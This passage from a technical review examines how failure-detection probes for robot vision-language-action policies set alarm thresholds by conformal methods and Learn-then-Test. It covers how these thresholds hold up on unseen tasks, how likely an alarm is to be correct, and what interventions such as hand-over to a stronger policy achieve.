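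This is the max-conformal rule applied to rescaled scores. Suppose q = 2. If successful rollouts average 0.1 with a spread of 0.05 at step 20, and 0.3 with a spread of 0.1 at step 60, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.5. A score of 0.35 therefore raises an alarm at step 20 but not at step 60. Rescaling leaves fewer successes for computing the quantile. About nine of 13 would remain, which would raise the lowest possible α from 1/14 to 1/10.

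Whether the extra flexibility helps depends on the policy. Park and colleagues compared the balanced accuracy of three kinds of threshold for their probe on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks.

| Threshold | OpenVLA | π0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| Constant, conformal | 83.3% | 70.3% |
| Changing over time, conformal | 83.4% | 89.2% |

The changing threshold can also make the alarm depend on elapsed time again. Park and colleagues extend the shorter, successful LIBERO rollouts to full length by repeating their last score. If the score is a running total, it keeps rising in a failed rollout but stays flat in the extended successes, so it may cross the threshold just because the robot is still moving.

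### An average over calibration sets

In both methods, the bound on false alarms holds on average over all the calibration sets that someone might have collected. An engineer has only one, and the threshold set from it may be too low by chance.

With 13 successes and α = 20%, the threshold is the second-highest peak. The true false-positive rate exceeds 20% if at most one of the 13 rollouts comes from the top fifth of all successful rollouts, which has probability

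0.8¹³ + 13 × 0.2 × 0.8¹² = 23%.

With 80 successes in the calibration set, the false-positive rate has about a 45% chance of exceeding the target, because its average across sets of this size is almost exactly the target. More data makes the excess smaller but not less frequent. The rate typically varies by about nine percentage points between calibration sets of 13 successes and by about four between sets of 80.

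Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated VLA-TuG on 14 LIBERO-X splits, each with 66 to 90 successes. On seen tasks, max-conformal met its false-positive target in 57% to 71% of runs, which is roughly what a correctly working rule should produce. The rule would be at fault only if its average false-positive rate were clearly above the target, and at a 20% target the average was 19.2%. Podolinsky and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that such methods can give a false sense of safety.

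### Bounding missed failures as well

Podolinsky and colleagues use Learn-then-Test (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2022) to get a different kind of guarantee, that the threshold is probably right for the calibration set at hand. They set targets of at most α for the false-positive rate and at least β for the early true-positive rate. With probability at least 90% over the choice of calibration set, every threshold that the procedure accepts meets both targets.

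The procedure tries 181 thresholds. For each one, it assumes that the threshold misses a target and computes how unlikely the calibration results would then be. It accepts the threshold only if the results would be very unlikely for both targets. The search starts at 40 different points and moves from low thresholds to high ones, stopping each run at the first threshold it rejects. To keep the overall chance of error at 10%, each test uses a level of 10%/40 = 0.25%.

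Suppose the calibration set has 80 successes and 100 failures, and the targets are α = 20% and β = 35%. If the true false-positive rate were 20%, the probability of six or fewer false alarms would be 0.18%, and the probability of seven or fewer would be 0.53%. The threshold can therefore cause at most six false alarms, or 7.5% of the successes, which is well below the 20% target. By the same calculation, it has to catch at least 50 of the 100 failures by their onset, well above the 35% target.

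If several thresholds pass, Podolinsky and colleagues use the one that catches the most failures early. If none passes, the procedure abstains and returns no threshold. An engineer then knows before deployment that the probe and the data can't support the targets, but not which of the two is the problem. With 13 successes, there is too little data to certify most useful targets, however good the probe is. Even a threshold that causes no false alarms on those 13 can't be certified for a false-positive target below about 37%. A 10% target needs at least 57 successes, even with no false alarms.

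With a false-positive target of 20% and an early-detection target of 35%, the procedure certified a threshold in seven of the 14 runs. That share partly reflects the choice of targets, because Podolinsky and colleagues picked 35% as the highest early-detection target they could certify in at least half of the runs. With a false-positive target of 10%, they did not certify a threshold in any run.

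Both targets held on seen tasks in all seven certified runs. The 90% guarantee covers all calibration sets and never counts an abstention as an error, so it is weaker for a user who has received a threshold. If half of all calibration sets lead to abstention, up to 20% of the certified thresholds could miss a target without violating the guarantee.

### What happens on unseen tasks

All of these guarantees require new rollouts to be exchangeable with the calibration rollouts. A new task breaks this assumption. If scores peak around 0.3 in successful rollouts of the calibration tasks and around 0.5 in successful rollouts of a new task, a threshold of 0.4 flags nearly every success on the new task. Even on familiar tasks, the bound applies to the false-positive rate over all tasks together, not to each task separately. With seven equally common tasks, an overall false-positive rate of 10% could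 mean 70% on one task and zero on the other six.

*SAFE* calibrates on seen tasks and tests on unseen ones in five settings. For OpenVLA on LIBERO and π0 on SimplerEnv, the false-positive rate stayed close to the target as Gu and colleagues varied α. In the other three settings, including the real Franka robot, it was above the target. These results come from a single random split, so they don't show how large the excess usually is. None of the other detectors they tested kept to the target in every setting either. Gu and colleagues also calibrated on the rollouts they had used to choose the probe's settings, which could make the threshold slightly too low even for seen tasks.

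Park and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability holds only approximately on unseen tasks. They found that their probe's average scores on successful rollouts looked similar on seen and unseen tasks. This is a reason to expect the threshold to transfer to unseen tasks, but it doesn't guarantee it.

In the LIBERO-X runs of Podolinsky and colleagues, all three ways of setting a threshold use the same probe's scores and a false-positive target of 20%, so they can be compared directly. All rates are averages over the runs that produced a threshold.

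| Method | Runs with a threshold | False-positive rate, seen → unseen | Early true-positive rate, seen → unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learn-then-Test | 7 of 14 | 10.4% → 15.5% | 58.1% → 37.0% |
| Max-conformal | 14 of 14 | 19.2% → 37.2% | 72.9% → 61.8% |
| Functional conformal | 14 of 14 | 18.0% → 30.7% | 54.4% → 47.0% |

On unseen tasks, five of the seven runs certified by Learn-then-Test met the false-positive target (71%), and four met the early-detection target (57%). The other two methods met the false-positive target in three of their 14 runs (21%).

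The comparison favours Learn-then-Test in two ways. Its percentages leave out the runs in which it abstained, which were probably the difficult ones. Its threshold is also set for a false-positive rate well below the target, so the rate can rise by half and still be acceptable. Max-conformal with a target of 10% instead of 20% gives almost the same rates as Learn-then-Test, across all 14 runs: 9.3% false positives on seen tasks and 15.6% on unseen ones, with early true-positive rates of 53.4% and 35.3%. Most of the robustness on new tasks seems to come from the safety margin. An engineer who expects new tasks could get a similar margin by halving max-conformal's α, but without any bound on missed failures.

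The percentages are also based on only ten distinct sets of unseen tasks, because the three runs with new tasks share one set and the three runs with new combinations share another.

A guarantee for new tasks would require calibrating over tasks rather than rollouts. An engineer could hold out a random sample of tasks from the probe's training, take one successful rollout from each, and apply the max-conformal rule to their peak scores. If a new task comes from the same pool as the calibration tasks, the false-alarm bound holds for its successful rollouts, on average over tasks. A 10% target would need at least nine calibration tasks. LIBERO-10 has too few tasks to hold out nine, but LIBERO-X, with 218, has enough. Gu, Park, Podolinsky and their colleagues calibrated on tasks that the probe had trained on. Calibrating on altered scenes, as Rajaprakash and colleagues did, brings the calibration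 set closer to deployment, but only for the kinds of change it includes.

### How likely an alarm is to be right

*SAFE* says that a score above the band justifies declaring failure with "nominal confidence 1 − α". This confidence level describes how rarely successful rollouts raise alarms, not how likely a rollout is to fail after an alarm. That probability, which the operator wants to know, also depends on how often the robot fails and what fraction of failures the probe catches.

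Let r be the share of rollouts that fail. By Bayes' rule,

P(failure | alarm) = r · TPR / (r · TPR + (1 − r) · FPR).

Podolinsky and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. The probability rises with the true-positive rate and falls with the false-positive rate, so the worst case under the two targets is a true-positive rate of β and a false-positive rate of α:

P(failure | alarm) ≥ r · β / (r · β + (1 − r) · α).

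Early detections are a subset of all detections, so the bound remains valid when some alarms come after the onset. The formula requires a bound on missed failures, which supplies β. The table gives the result for α = 20% and β = 35%, per 1,000 rollouts.

| Share of rollouts that fail | True alarms, at least | False alarms, at most | Probability that an alarm is right, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
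| 58% (LIBERO-X) | 203 | 84 | 71% |
| 14.8% (π0 on LIBERO-10) | 52 | 170 | 23% |
| 5% | 17.5 | 190 | 8% |

The 71% that Podolinsky and colleagues report is therefore largely due to the benchmark's high failure rate. Someone who knew only that rate would already predict failure with 58% confidence. On a robot that fails once in 20 attempts, the same two targets would allow about 11 false alarms for every true one.

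These are worst cases, and VLA-TuG did better than its targets. At its average rates on seen tasks (10.4% false positives and 58.1% early detection), at least 23% of alarms would be correct for a robot that fails 5% of the time. Even if the probe caught every failure, only 34% would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct in the worst case, with β still at 35%, α would have to be about 1.8%. Certifying that with Learn-then-Test would require more than 320 successful calibration runs without a false alarm.

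The failure rate can also change after calibration. In some LIBERO-X runs with new skills, it differed considerably between the calibration and held-out tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest updating the estimate with a moving average during operation. As a policy improves and fails less often, a larger share of alarms are false, even if the probe's error rates stay the same.

### What an alarm is for

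The harm from a false alarm depends on how the robot responds. Stopping makes an attempt fail that would have succeeded. A retry takes a few extra seconds if the robot can safely back away, and a call for help takes someone's attention. A threshold that is reasonable for a retry may therefore be far too low for a stop. Podolinsky and colleagues propose using VLA-TuG's predicted failure mode to choose the response, for example by preparing for the riskiest of its three most likely modes.

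Podolinsky and colleagues also show interventions, but only as demonstrations. In a simulated task, the robot is about to put a bowl into the wrong compartment of a drainer. The alarm pauses the VLA, a hand-written correction moves the gripper to the left, and the VLA resumes and succeeds. On the real robot, a similar correction helps the gripper pick up a mushroom that it would probably have missed. Although the abstract refers to steering that "improves task success", they report no success rates with and without it and list the lack of an evaluation as a limitation. *ProbeAct* (2026) also corrects the robot's movements during a rollout, but it uses a probe to read object positions from the activations and hand-written rules to detect failed grasps.

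Park and colleagues measured a gain in success rate when they used their probe to choose actions rather than to raise an alarm. At every step they sampled several action chunks from π0, scored each with the probe and executed the one with the lowest failure score. Success on held-out LIBERO-10 rollouts rose from 83.4% to 87.4%. They give no error estimate for the four-point difference, and sampling several chunks at every step loses some of the speed that makes a probe attractive.

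*AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tested a probe that triggers a hand-over from one model to another. SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, controls a simulated robot on LIBERO-Spatial. An MLP probe computes a failure score from SmolVLA's activations, and when the score crosses a threshold, π0.5 takes over for at least 30 actions. The probe had a ROC-AUC of 76.4% over the first 30% of the rollout. Chen ran each of 700 starting situations with and without the hand-over, and also ran two controls in which π0.5 took over for a similar share of the time regardless of the probe's score.

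| When π0.5 takes over | Failures rescued, of 646 | Successes lost, of 54 | Overall success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 7.7% |
| When the probe raises an alarm | 65 | 10 | 15.6% |
| Same amount and timing, chosen without the score | 30 | 17 | 9.6% |
| At random steps | 33 | 10 | 11.0% |

The alarm rescued about twice as many failures as either control, so its timing was informative. The size of the advantage is less certain because the simulator can give different outcomes from the same start. When Chen recomputed the results using repeated runs for 212 of the situations, the typical lead over the two controls fell from about five percentage points to between two and three, but it never disappeared.

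Returning the robot to an earlier state and letting it try again worked better, raising success to 20.5%, although the paper is inconsistent about which policy made the new attempt. π0.5 succeeded 36.0% of the time when it controlled the robot throughout. In a pilot, SmolVLA had succeeded about 33% of the time and π0.5 about 95%, so the low rates in the full experiment are hard to interpret.

Chen's threshold also gives a weaker guarantee than the other probes' thresholds do. It is meant to limit false alarms to 10% of the steps in successful rollouts, not 10% of the rollouts. If each step had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, about 88% of successful 20-step rollouts (1 − 0.9²⁰) would raise at least one. Real steps are correlated, which lowers the figure, but Chen notes that the threshold gives no clean guarantee for whole rollouts.

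False alarms did little damage in this experiment because SmolVLA had so few successes to lose. The hand-over rescued 10.1% of failures but spoiled 18.5% of successes. If those two rates stayed the same for a better policy, the hand-over would raise overall success only when

0.101 · r > 0.185 · (1 − r),

that is, when the policy fails more than about 65% of the time. With only 54 successes, the break-even point could plausibly lie anywhere from 50% to 75%. A better policy would also have different rates, and a stronger backup would spoil fewer successes. But a policy that fails 15% of the time would need an intervention that rescues failures at almost six times the rate at which it spoils successes.
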